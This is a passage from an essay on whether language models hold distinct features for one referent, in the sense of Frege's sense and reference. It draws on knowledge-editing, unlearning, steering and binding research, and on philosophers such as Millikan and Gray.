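The fourth condition for a Frege case concerns what the rest of the network does with the two features. Researchers could test this directly by changing one feature and then asking about the entity through the other. If the model connects the two, the change should carry over. Nobody seems to have run the full test on a pair of individual features, but partial versions exist for facts, languages and objects in pictures.

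### The two-way test

Suppose a model has one feature for pictures of the Eiffel Tower and another for its name. Researchers would change the picture feature and ask the same questions twice, once with a picture and once with the name. They would then undo the change and repeat the test with the name feature. As controls, they would repeat everything with a change of equal size in a random direction and ask about other towers.

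We usually learn little by removing the picture feature and then asking the model about the name, because features with separate routes are rarely active together. If the removal affects the answer, the name must have activated the picture feature through some link. We learn more by changing what the model does with a feature, for example by altering the weights that lead out of it.

The toy network shows why the test has to run in both directions. It originally outputs yes to "Is it a planet?" under both names, with a weight of +2 from each of H and P. The table shows the scores after one of these weights changes to −3.

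| Network | H's weight changed: "Hesperus" | H's weight changed: "Phosphorus" | P's weight changed: "Hesperus" | P's weight changed: "Phosphorus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | −3 (no) | +2 (yes) | +2 (yes) | −3 (no) |
| Two-way link | −1 (no) | −1 (no) | −1 (no) | −1 (no) |
| H copies to P only | −1 (no) | +2 (yes) | −1 (no) | −3 (no) |

Changing only P's weight would not distinguish the one-way link from the two-way link, and changing only H's weight would not distinguish the one-way link from no link.

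The first row also shows that the test can create the difference it detects. Before the change, the network without a link gave the same answer to this question under both names. The change would also create a difference in a network whose two features were redundant for every question, if each had its own outgoing weights. So when a change fails to carry over, the two features have separate connections, but the model may not have treated them differently before the intervention.

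| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Each change affects both routes | The model connects the features, or has only one |
| Each change affects only its own route | The features work separately. This is a Frege case if the model also treated them differently beforehand and doesn't identify them |
| One change affects both routes, the other only its own | The link runs in one direction |
| A change affects neither route | The model doesn't use that feature here, or another feature takes over |
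| The random direction has the same effect | The change did general damage |

### Editing a fact under one name

Knowledge editing alters a model's weights to change a single fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for checking whether related facts change too. One of its tests uses aliases. For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model must name the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson.

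Accuracy on this test was at least 86.8% for every combination of model, editing method and set of facts. It was much lower on the logical consequences of an edit. After edits with a method called ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of these right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

The alias result is weaker evidence against Frege cases than it looks, because the benchmark leaves out the pairs of names most likely to produce one. Cohen and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. A model that knew Prince's siblings under "Prince" but not under "Prince Roger Nelson" would therefore not have been scored on that alias. Pairs for which a model answers correctly under only one name were common in the RedirectQA pilot, so this filter could remove many of them. The benchmark also doesn't check whether an edit changes facts about other people,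 so an edit that gave everyone the same new sibling would still get a perfect score on aliases.

Alias accuracy in newer results is just as hard to interpret without the other scores. *SUIT* (2025) reports it for 100 edits to facts about popular subjects. Two methods, SUIT and AlphaEdit, scored 100%, while an older one, MEMIT, scored 13.1%. But MEMIT also scored only 7.4% on preserving facts that the edit should have left alone, so its low alias accuracy is probably due to damage to the model rather than a failure of the edit to carry over from one name to another. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that such scores cover only the edits that worked, which numbered from 18 to 99 depending on the condition.

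These alias scores don't measure whether the model takes the two names to refer to one person. *UniEdit* (2025) comes closer by asking an edited model whether two descriptions refer to the same entity. Asking both kinds of question about the same pairs of names would cover more of the fourth condition.

### Editing a fact in one language

For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 facts about subjects such as Chinese history and literature, translated them into English, and edited models in Chinese, English or both. The table shows how well Llama3-8B gave the new answers after 1,000 edits in one language or 1,000 in each.

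| Editing method | Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| MEMIT | Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8% | 19.5% |
| PMET | English | 43.2% | 19.6% |

MEMIT's English edits score much higher when tested in Chinese than its Chinese edits do when tested in English, but the unedited model may already have had a similar gap. The table omits the unedited model's scores, though we can estimate them from PMET's, which are almost the same whichever language the researchers edited. PMET's edits therefore probably had little effect in either language. If so, the unedited model would score about 43% in Chinese and 19.5% in English, and MEMIT's edits hardly carried over in either direction. An unedited model can score this high because the score counts matching tokens, so a wrong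 answer can earn partial credit.

Hu and colleagues also edited a single fact to have different new values in Chinese and English, and the model then answered differently in each language. Pierre's beliefs about London conflict in the same way, though here the edits produced the conflict. The weight changes for the two languages were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.027–0.042.

In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) investigated why edits made in one language fail to carry over to others. They edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and measured how often it then assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one. With the AlphaEdit method on one dataset, it did so for 97% of facts in English, 90% in German and between 54% and 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. These figures don't measure carry-over alone, since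 with another method, ROME, the score was higher in German (73%) than in English (51%), the language of the edits.

Methods like ROME make the model add a vector *r*₁ to its activations when it reads the subject's English name. When it reads the name in another language, it adds only α*r*₁, where α depends on how closely the internal state for that name matches the state for the English one. Producing the new answer in the other language would have required a different vector, *r*₂. Verma and colleagues split *r*₂ into a part along *r*₁, which they write γ*r*₁, and a part perpendicular to it, *r*⊥. The size of the miss is then

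|*r*₂ − α*r*₁|² / |*r*₁|² = (γ − α)² + |*r*⊥|² / |*r*₁|²

For Urdu at layer 20, the average values are α = 0.015, γ = 0.197 and |*r*⊥| / |*r*₁| = 0.882. The first term is about 0.03 and the second about 0.78, so nearly all of the miss is in the perpendicular part. An Urdu name that triggered the edit more strongly would barely reduce the miss.

Verma and colleagues confirmed this by training the model to give matching names more similar states. For Urdu, α rose from 0.015 to 0.517, and the share of facts for which the model preferred the new answer rose from 47% to 59%. For German, α rose from 0.212 to 0.858, but the share fell from 73% to 61%.

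Only α bears on whether the model connects the two names. It stayed below 0.08 at every layer for Hindi and Urdu, which is some evidence that their names lead to different states from the English ones. The perpendicular part is weaker evidence. Because *r*₁ has to produce an English word and *r*₂ an Urdu one, the two vectors could differ even if the model had a single feature for the subject. Verma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out shared representations. Applying the same method to David Guetta and Jack Back would avoid this problem, since the answer would be the same English word under both names.

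Editing a fact in one language does sometimes change it in languages where it was not edited. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports this for its method, LangEdit.

### Unlearning in one language

Unlearning trains a model to stop giving particular information. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 invented authors in one language. They then trained it, in the same language or another, to reply "I don't know" to questions about two of these authors. The table shows how this changed the model's score on those questions in the language it had learned the facts in.

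| Language of the facts | Score before | Unlearned in the same language | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in German | Unlearned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | – | −17 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | – | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −29 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −11 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 | +2 | – |

Unlearning facts in one language only partly removed them in others, and the effect varied by language. Unlearning in English lowered the German score by 41 points, but unlearning in German lowered the English score by only 17. The effects were largest between languages that use the Latin alphabet, where an invented author's name is probably spelled the same way. Those language pairs are poor candidates for a Frege case, because the model may in effect have only one name for the author. Unlearning in other languages had almost no effect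 when the facts were in Chinese.

That doesn't mean the model had separate features for each author's Chinese and English names. A model that had learned the facts in English scored only 14 on questions in Chinese, but it gained 29 points when Xiang and colleagues told it to answer in English. Evidently it could use some of what it had learned in English when questioned in Chinese. Unlearning also mainly changed the late layers, and left the similarity between languages largely intact in the early and middle ones. It may therefore have suppressed answers in one language without affecting the model's shared representation of the author. A direction estimated from English questions partly reversed the suppression in the other languages too, while random directions of equal size did much less.

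How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse 8B about the same kind of invented authors in ten languages at once. Unlearning in one language then mostly left the other languages unaffected, though it partly carried over between related or widely used languages such as English and French. This model had learned every fact ten times, so it could have stored ten copies of each even if it had one feature for each author.

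Carry-over can also be a side effect of damage. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), one unlearning method applied in English or Japanese made the target facts almost inaccessible in every language tested. But when forgetting was strong, the model often lost other knowledge too. After unlearning in Arabic with another method, the score for facts the model should have kept was 0.596 in Arabic and averaged 0.030 in the other languages. If the model were tested only on the target facts, such damage would look like a successful change to a shared feature.

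### Steering across languages

Steering transfers between languages more easily, at least for general properties of a text. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared sentiment directions estimated from single languages with one estimated from several languages together. Most of the cosine similarities were above 0.98, and the lowest was 0.937, for Javanese in Qwen-3. Some of this similarity may come from the data that the multilingual direction shares with the single-language ones.

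*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) tested whether directions from one language could make models write figuratively in another. Success on its main measure rose from 12.1% to 20.4% on average over 408 comparisons. The gain depended on both the language that supplied the direction and the language it was applied to.

Sentiment and figurative style don't pick out an individual, so neither result is direct evidence about Frege cases. Both results fit the earlier evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares features for general concepts across languages. A direction for positive sentiment could work in every language even if a direction for one author did not.

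### Where an object is and what the question asks about it

The most direct interventions on features for objects come from Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*. They gave models scenes with two or three coloured shapes and asked questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" Here the square is the target, the object to locate, and the triangle is a landmark. The correct answer reverses if the two shapes swap places in the scene or swap roles in the question.

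The study tested vision-language models on images and on written descriptions of the same scenes, and tested each model's underlying language model on the descriptions. Models often got one question right and its reversed version wrong. On photographs of real objects, one version of LLaVA-1.6 answered 89% of the original questions correctly, but got both questions in a pair right only 81% of the time when the roles changed and 78% when the positions changed.

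Activation patching showed where the models use information about position. The answer depended on the tokens for the scene in the early to middle layers, then on the words for the objects in the question, and finally on the last token before the answer. Copying all the visual tokens from a scene with the positions swapped made three models switch answers in 51–69% of cases, averaged over layers. Copying them also changed the position information at the objects' names.

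To isolate position, Song and colleagues took the model's state at an object's name in the question and subtracted the average state for that kind of object, such as blue squares. They averaged what remained separately for objects on the left and objects on the right, using many of each. They added the difference between the two averages to the state at one object's name and subtracted it from the state at the other's, as if the objects had swapped places. The table shows how often this reversed the answer at the most effective layer.

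| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Description, same model | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Description, language model alone | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Random directions of equal size had much weaker effects, as did directions from shuffled labels.

The researchers found a second direction for an object's role by comparing the state for the same object when it was the target and when it was the landmark. They averaged over two word orders so that the order of the names could not explain the difference. Steering against this direction weakened the models' preference for the correct answer more than steering along random perpendicular directions did. Strengthening it also helped on photographs. The models answered more pairs with reversed roles entirely correctly in all nine combinations of model and input. Pixtral improved the most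 when it worked from descriptions, from 57.8% to 65.7% in the vision-language model and from 50.0% to 58.8% in its language model.

### Is the role a sense?

Paperno (2026) presents these results as evidence about sense in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, a talk about the same work, though the paper itself does not. He treats position as a property of the referent because it changes with the scene but not when the question's roles are reversed. He treats role as a component of sense because it changes with the question but not with the scene. Since researchers can decode and steer position and role separately, he concludes that they have turned Frege's distinction between sense and reference into an experiment.

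The experiments separate position from role, but role is a poor match for Frege's notion of sense. Replacing a name in a simple sentence with another that has the same referent but a different sense can't make a true sentence false, but exchanging the roles can. If "The square is left of the triangle" is true, "The triangle is left of the square" is false. Similarly, "Brutus" has different roles in "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Caesar killed Brutus" but the same sense.

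An object also has its role only within a particular question. Someone who thinks of Venus as the evening star can ask whether it is larger than Mars, or whether Mars is larger than it, and think of Venus in the same way both times. If every change of role were a change of sense, they would have to think of Venus differently in each question.

Position is arguably the better candidate for a sense. "Hesperus" presents Venus partly by where it appears in the sky, and "the shape on the left" presents a shape by its position. But Song and colleagues subtracted what was specific to each kind of object, so the position direction doesn't identify any particular object. It is closer to a feature for "left" than to one for the blue square.

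Changing the visual tokens changes the model's state at an object's name, which is the more useful result for Frege cases. The model passes information, at least about position, from the picture to the word. It could not pass information in the other direction in these experiments, because the scene came before the question and each token can use information only from earlier tokens. Testing both directions would also require prompts that put the question first.

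The same setup could test for a Frege case if the questions used two descriptions of one object. In a scene with a blue square above a green triangle and a red circle off to one side, "the blue square" and "the shape above the triangle" have the same referent. Researchers could mention both descriptions, then steer the position represented at one of them and ask questions using each. If the answer changed only when the question used the steered description, the model would be storing the object's position separately for each description.

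### Consequences for probes, edits and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect something, such as a mention of a particular person. If the training examples contain only the person's English name, the probe may miss an alias or a photograph of them. A probe that works on names in an early layer could also miss the same subject in a picture, because some models, such as LLaVA, recognize pictured subjects only in later layers.

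An edit has the same weakness, and it can also create an inconsistency. Correcting a fact in English may leave the old answer in Urdu. Verma and colleagues are particularly concerned about safety corrections, and they recommend testing edits in every language people will use with the model. Aliases get less attention, and according to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), multilingual benchmarks of factual knowledge don't seem to have analysed alternative names for the subject at all.

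Before claiming that a feature represents an entity, or that an intervention has changed what a model does with it, researchers should test several things:

- **Other routes.** They should ask about the entity through aliases, other languages and, if the model accepts them, pictures. A result from English text supports a claim about English text.
- **The unchanged model.** Without its scores, partial credit for wrong answers can look like carry-over, as it may in the CLM-Bench results.
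- **Both directions.** Carry-over from English to German tells us little about carry-over from German to English.
- **Other entities, and random directions of equal size.** A change that affects everyone's siblings has not found a feature for Prince.
- **Names the model knew beforehand.** They should report separately on names under which the model already answered correctly and names under which it did not. The first group shows whether a change carries over between two working names. The second includes rare names, but also any pairs that the model had never connected.
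- **The identity itself.** If a change doesn't carry over, they should ask the model whether the two names refer to the same thing, since it may have learned this without using it.

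## How can a model record that two features stand for the same thing?

A Frege case ends when the thinker learns that two of her ideas are about the same thing. A woman who finds out that her neighbour wrote the novels she admires can combine what she knows about the neighbour with what she knows about the author, and conclude that a novelist lives next door. A network would have to change so that what it has learned through one feature becomes available through the other. It could merge the two features, but Millikan describes several other ways to get the same effect.

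### Ways of marking sameness

In the philosopher P. F. Strawson's model, a person's knowledge is like a map with a dot for each individual and lines for the facts about them. Learning that Cicero is Tully removes one of two dots and moves its lines to the other. In the duplicates model, thoughts are like sentences, and two thoughts are about the same thing if they contain the same mental word. The synchrony model comes from neuroscience. In monkeys and cats, neurons that respond to different properties of one object tend to fire in step, which may be how the brain represents that a colour and a shape belong together. In the "Christmas lights" model, strong connections make the units for one object light up together. In the anaphor model, a later representation points back to an earlier one, as a pronoun does.

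| Model | What marks sameness | Possible counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | A single dot | One merged feature that both names activate |
| Duplicates | The same mental word, used twice | Copies of one vector at two places in a text |
| Synchrony | Firing in step | Joint activation of two features |
| Christmas lights | A strong connection | A learned weight through which one feature activates the other |
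| Anaphor | A pointer to an earlier representation | Attention from a later token to an earlier one |

Each of these counts as a marker under Millikan's test only if the system relies on it when combining information. It is not enough that it occurs when two representations share a referent. For example, if A is smaller than B, and C is smaller than D, a thinker can conclude that A is smaller than D only by taking B and C to be the same. The two-way link in the toy network passes this test, because cutting it changes the answers. Joint activation alone does not pass, since features for Paris and the Eiffel Tower, which have different referents, also activate together. The bridge scores between CLIP's image and text latents have the same limitation.

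Representing a thing twice in the same way is also different from recognising that it is the same thing. Someone can see one apple on two occasions, from the same angle and in the same light, without realising that it is the same apple. A text about two men called John may activate the same name feature for both, but the model still has to distinguish them.

### Binding IDs

The clearest evidence for markers that a language model uses comes from research on binding, which is how a model keeps track of what belongs with what in a text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B passages that placed, for example, Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, and asked which city each person lives in. The model's state for each name or country turned out to be roughly a sum of two vectors:

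state at "Alice" = *alice* + *p*₁, state at "France" = *france* + *c*₁

state at "Bob" = *bob* + *p*₂, state at "Thailand" = *thailand* + *c*₂

Feng and Steinhardt call the matching pair of vectors *p*₁ and *c*₁ a binding ID. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country whose vector matches hers. They estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over many passages, then used that difference to swap the IDs.

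| Change to the model's states | Original answer kept, first person | Original answer kept, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

After either swap alone, the model puts Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both restores the original answers because each person's ID again matches the ID of the right country.

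Binding IDs therefore pass Millikan's test and are closest to the duplicates model. But they record that Alice and France belong together in this text, which is different from recording that two things are identical, and they don't record who Alice is. IDs taken from a task about coloured shapes still gave 71% accuracy on passages about three people and their countries, where chance is 33%. A vector that can tag Alice in one text and a green square in another is more like a reusable label than a name.

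A model seems to assign binding IDs in the order that a text mentions things. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traced binding to a part of activation space that mainly encodes this order. According to *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), exchanging two names in a text changes the binding IDs, but rewriting a fact in the passive voice does not. Two names for one man would therefore probably start with two IDs. Paperno compares binding IDs to the file cards of the linguist Irene Heim, who imagined that a listener keeps a card for each thing a conversation mentions. A listener who hears about Jack Back and then about David Guetta would start two cards, and would combine them only on learning that both names refer to the same man.

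Binding IDs could show whether a model does the equivalent. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two IDs close together, the model could no longer tell which country went with which person. That is a failure for two different people, but it would be the right result for two names of one person. Researchers could check whether the IDs for "Jack Back" and "David Guetta" move closer together after the prompt states that they are the same person.

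### Pointers

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found something close to the anaphor model. They gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked it what one of them believes a container holds. The model stores one copy of an ordering ID, the address, with the drink and another, the pointer, at the end of the question. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the drink.

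An activation patching experiment separated the pointer from the drink. In one story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In another, it was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Copying the activations at the last token of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story changed the answer to "tea" when done after layer 56. When done between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story and the right answer to neither question. At those layers, the activations must have pointed to the first drink without yet containing any particular drink.

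Order alone is unreliable in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". In lists of 20 groups, order accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour in the middle of the list. The models also used the words in the question and a direct pointer to the answer. When the researchers copied a pointer to "cod" into a text that didn't mention cod, the model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied activations from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

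These pointers lead to places in the current text, so a model cannot use one to reach a name that isn't in the text. A model stores what it learned about David Guetta during training in its weights, and none of these experiments tests whether the weights connect him with Jack Back.

### Telling a model that Jack Back is David Guetta

These experiments also use no aliases. The question uses the same name as the text, so spelling alone can connect the two mentions. If a prompt states that Jack Back is David Guetta, the result should depend on where the other facts are.

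If the identity statement and the relevant facts are all in the prompt, pointers may be enough. Suppose the prompt says that Jack Back is David Guetta and that David Guetta is staying in Lyon, then asks where Jack Back is staying. The model can look back from "Jack Back" to the identity statement, find "David Guetta", and look back from that name to "Lyon".

It is less clear what happens with facts stored in the weights, such as Guetta's birthplace. Early layers retrieve such facts at the last token of a name. By the time the model has connected the question's "Jack Back" with "David Guetta", it may be past those layers, as happens with pictures in the LLaVA models. But the identity statement contains the name "David Guetta", so the early layers may already have retrieved his birthplace at the last token of that name. Later attention heads could copy it from there, and the model would answer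 correctly without merging the two features.

Facts could pass in the other direction too. If the model associates a record only with Jack Back, it could use the "Jack Back" token in the statement to answer a question about Guetta. But the two directions are not quite symmetrical, because each token can use information only from earlier tokens. In "Jack Back is David Guetta", only the state at "David Guetta" can include information from the other name. A good test would state the identity in both orders and ask about both names.

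The closest existing evidence suggests that stored facts transfer only partly between two such features. Liu and colleagues added the subject's English name to questions in other languages, and the models' answers became only somewhat more consistent. Their study measured answers, so it doesn't show what happened to the features.

Researchers could test how a model records an identity by comparing its latents at "Jack Back" in a question that follows either "Jack Back is David Guetta" or "Jack Back toured with David Guetta". If a Guetta latent is active there only after the identity statement, the model has already connected the two names at that point, at least for this prompt. If the latents are the same in both cases, but the model fails to answer correctly when researchers block attention to the earlier "David Guetta", it is relying on a pointer to the earlier name.

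### Learning an identity in training

A model can use an identity stated in its prompt only while that prompt is present. Training can store the identity permanently, but the model may then be able to use it in fewer ways. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to choose which of four names matched a description. When its prompt included statements that gave the name before the description, it was almost always right. After further training on the same statements, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names that it had learned to produce as completions.

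When the researchers had a model write rephrasings and reversals of the statements and added these to the training data, training worked about as well as prompting. The trained model then no longer had to work out the reverse itself. In another dataset, models learned some reversals without these additions when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model that has read that birds include eagles may be more likely to accept that eagles are birds if it has also read that eagles have wings.

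Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the reversal curse occurs because models form one representation of an entity in early layers, when they read its name, and a different one in late layers, when they predict its name. A model could then be in something like a Frege case with only one name, rather like Kripke's Peter, who hears "Paderewski" in two contexts and doesn't realize that it names the same man.

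In one set of experiments, models learned to reverse facts when each entity had a single vector, a version of Strawson's dot. With 50,000 training entities, the models scored about 0.95 on a measure where 1 means always ranking the right answer first. When the researchers gave the entities two-token names instead, accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0%.

Wang and Sun also show how training on one name can affect another. Suppose that hidden activations *q* produce the representation of "David Guetta" and hidden activations *r* produce that of "Jack Back". If training on a sentence about Guetta pushes his representation in direction *g*, then

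change for "David Guetta" ∝ (*q* · *q*) *g*, change for "Jack Back" ∝ (*r* · *q*) *g*

With *q* = (0, 1, 1) and *r* = (1, 1, 0), the products are 2 and 1, so Jack Back's representation moves half as far. Wang and Sun regard this as interference, because names that overlap usually belong to different people, but it would be useful for two names of one person. However, the overlap depends partly on spelling, so "David Guetta" may well share more with "David Bowie" than with "Jack Back". One of their remedies gives each distinct name its own vector, which they acknowledge would hinder learning if two names were synonyms.

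Training that overcomes the reversal curse may teach a model the reverse of each fact as a separate entry, without linking two representations. Coda-Forno and colleagues hold this view, and their masking experiments fit it. Gemma's accuracy on reversed facts fell to zero if training never required the model to predict the name that came first.

The 50% accuracy that Ma and colleagues achieved with trivial statements also depended on the wording. The plainest statement, "The name of Alice is Alice", didn't work in their language model, which often output Bob as Bob's wife. They succeeded with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", along with repeated statements of who the husband was. This wording is still nearly trivial, but it connects a name with a description, as "Hesperus is Phosphorus" connects two names. Even with this wording, accuracy fell from nearly 100% for one-token names to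 10% for three-token names.

### Does it matter which marker a system uses?

Millikan argues that all these ways of marking sameness do the same thing, and that modes of presentation therefore have no explanatory role.

1. Something marks two representations as having the same referent only if the system uses it to decide which information to combine.
2. Once a system has marked two representations as the same, it treats them as interchangeable, so in effect it has one representation.
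3. A thinker who has identified Cicero with Tully therefore has one way of thinking of him, and all their beliefs about him belong to it.
4. If the identification is wrong, that one representation stands for two people, and the thinker can't discover this by reflection.
5. A mode of presentation is supposed to have only one referent, and a rational thinker is supposed to be able to tell one mode from another.
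6. Nothing in such a system meets this description, so modes of presentation explain nothing about it.

Step 2 is easy to accept for a merged dot but less obvious for a mental equals sign, another model Millikan considers, which links "Cicero" and "Tully" while keeping both. Millikan replies that two marks are the same word if their user treats them as the same, just as two pronunciations of "schedule" are one word in English, so a mind that treats "Cicero" and "Tully" alike has made them one mental word. Millikan argues this way for the equals sign and duplicates, but gives no separate argument for synchrony, Christmas lights or anaphor.

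Defending modes of presentation as ways of recognising a thing faces two problems. You may recognise a friend by her face, her voice or what other people say about her, but what you learn in each way goes to the same dot, with no record of how you recognised her. So none of your beliefs about her belongs to one way of recognising her more than another. Each way of recognising her is also fallible, so none is guaranteed to have only one referent.

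Millikan thinks a follower of Frege can avoid the conclusion only by assuming that how a mind uses a thought has no effect on what the thought is about, and that whatever fixes a thought's referent is entirely inside the mind. She rejects both assumptions. Without the second, two thoughts could seem identical to the thinker and still have different referents.

The toy network partly supports step 2 and partly challenges it. With a two-way link between H and P, the score is 1 for both dusk and dawn, whichever name the question uses. A network with one merged feature and a weight of +1 for each question would give the same scores. But if Hesperus turns out not to be Phosphorus, cutting the link restores the original answers, because H and P still have different outgoing weights. The merged network can't recover those answers because it has only one set of outgoing weights.

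Millikan considers a similar exception in a footnote. A system could keep a log of its identifications and undo one that proved false, and its beliefs might then count as held under different modes of presentation. Millikan dismisses this as psychologically implausible, since nobody keeps a log of every time they recognised their mother. A network with linked features would not need a log to separate what it learned before the link formed. After that, both features would be active whenever either name appeared, so training would attach new facts to both. Cutting the link would not separate those facts. An identity stated only in a prompt is easier to undo, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

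## Do distinct features for one referent require sense-like content?

Suppose a network has two features, H and P, that meet all four conditions for a Frege case about Venus. Frege argued from a difference between names to a difference in sense, and a similar argument applies to features:

1. H and P have the same referent.
2. H and P affect the network's behaviour differently.
3. If two features affect behaviour differently, they differ in content.
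4. So H and P differ in content.
5. So there is more to a feature's content than its referent.

The four conditions guarantee steps 1 and 2, and the conclusions follow if step 3 is true. Step 3 resembles a principle that Gray finds behind Frege's puzzle, namely that the meaning of a sentence determines its cognitive significance, which includes what evidence would lead someone to accept it. Gray points out that nobody has defined cognitive significance precisely. Meaning affects how people respond to sentences, but other things may too, so people could respond differently to sentences with the same meaning. Likewise, features with the same content could affect a model differently. The LLaVA models recognise a pictured glacier too late for their early layers to retrieve facts about it. The delay changes their answers, but it is a poor reason to say that the models represent something different.

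Gray describes two people any theory must distinguish. Neither knows that Bob Dylan is Robert Zimmerman. Xavier thinks Dylan is a musician and Zimmerman is from Minnesota, while Wyatt thinks Dylan is both. They attribute the same two properties to the same man, but only Wyatt can conclude that some musician is from Minnesota. A model would be like Xavier if it stored one fact with each of two features, and like Wyatt if it stored both facts with the same feature.

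### Senses

For a Fregean, Wyatt's beliefs involve one sense and Xavier's involve two. This answer is attractive mainly because senses can explain why a thinker's responses are reasonable. Someone who thinks of Venus as the bright object in the west after sunset has a reason to expect it at dusk and no reason to expect it at dawn. If we knew only that this person had two symbols for Venus, we couldn't tell which symbol went with which expectation.

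Senses also help explain features for things that don't exist. Schüle's list of Frege's conditions on sense includes that a word may have a sense without a referent, and Frege's example was "Odysseus". A language model presumably has different features for Odysseus and Father Christmas. If a feature's content were just its referent, neither feature would have any content, and we would have to explain their difference in some other way.

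Another argument comes from thoughts about oneself. In an example from *The Components of Content* (1995), a man who believes "I am in danger" takes evasive action. If he learns that a certain man is in danger but doesn't realise that he is that man, he might act differently. The referent and the danger are the same in both cases, so it is natural to explain the difference in behaviour by how he thinks of himself.

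It is hard to say what a sense is. Frege tended to specify senses with descriptions, but Gray reports that many philosophers think the view that names work through descriptions has been refuted. Some Fregeans reply that we display a sense just by using the name. On their view, "'Bob Dylan' refers to Bob Dylan" and "'Robert Zimmerman' refers to Robert Zimmerman" display different senses. Critics object that this doesn't explain the difference independently of the names. Labelling one latent "Hesperus" and another "Phosphorus" has the same weakness, because the labels rely on our understanding of the names and don't explain how the latents differ.

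Another option is to make the name part of the content, so that a belief about Dylan involves both the man and the word "Dylan". But then, as Gray notes, sentences in different languages could never express the same thing. "London" and "Londres" would differ in content even in a model that used one feature for both names.

*Linguistic Cognition Understanding and Millian Modes of Presentation* (2023) raises the possibility of a "Millian" mode of presentation, which affects how a thinker responds to a proposition without changing what the proposition represents. On the classical picture, a Fregean mode of presentation is directly before the thinker's mind, and the thinker reaches the referent by way of it. The toy network just multiplies H's activation by a weight. Nothing in it inspects H and works out that H stands for Venus. If Millian modes exist, step 3 is ambiguous. It is trivially true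 if "content" covers everything that affects thinking, and false if "content" means what a feature represents.

Some philosophers also distrust senses because Frege took them to exist independently of any mind. *Sense, Mentalese, and Ontology* (Beck, 2013) argues that Fregeans can withstand this objection. For networks, the more practical problem is how to count senses. If every difference between internal states made a new sense, retraining a model from a different random seed would give it new senses. If we counted latents, even training a new SAE would seem to give the model new senses, although the model itself would be unchanged. Two models might then never share a sense, whereas Frege held that many people can grasp the same one.

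### Can two models share a sense?

Two networks can behave identically without sharing any direction. Network A in the table is the toy network without a link. Network B represents each name as a mixture of two neurons, and its weights compensate for this.

| Network | Activations for "Hesperus" | Activations for "Phosphorus" | Weights for "Is it visible at dusk?" | Score for "Hesperus" | Score for "Phosphorus" |
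|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, −2) | 3 (yes) | −2 (no) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (3.4, 1.2) | 3 (yes) | −2 (no) |

For "Hesperus", B computes (3.4 × 0.6) + (1.2 × 0.8) = 3. With similar adjustments to its other weights, B gives the same answers as A to every question. If each direction had its own sense, A and B would have no senses in common. A Fregean should therefore identify senses by something more general than directions.

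Frege did not always require people to share a sense. In a footnote to "On Sense and Reference", he allows that one person may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and Alexander's teacher, and another as Alexander's teacher who was born in Stagira. He thought we could tolerate such differences if the referent was the same, but that a rigorous science should avoid them. Michaelson and Textor, in *Tolerating Sense Variation*, explain this by reading Frege as requiring a shared sense when people reason together about a question, but not when they only coordinate their actions.

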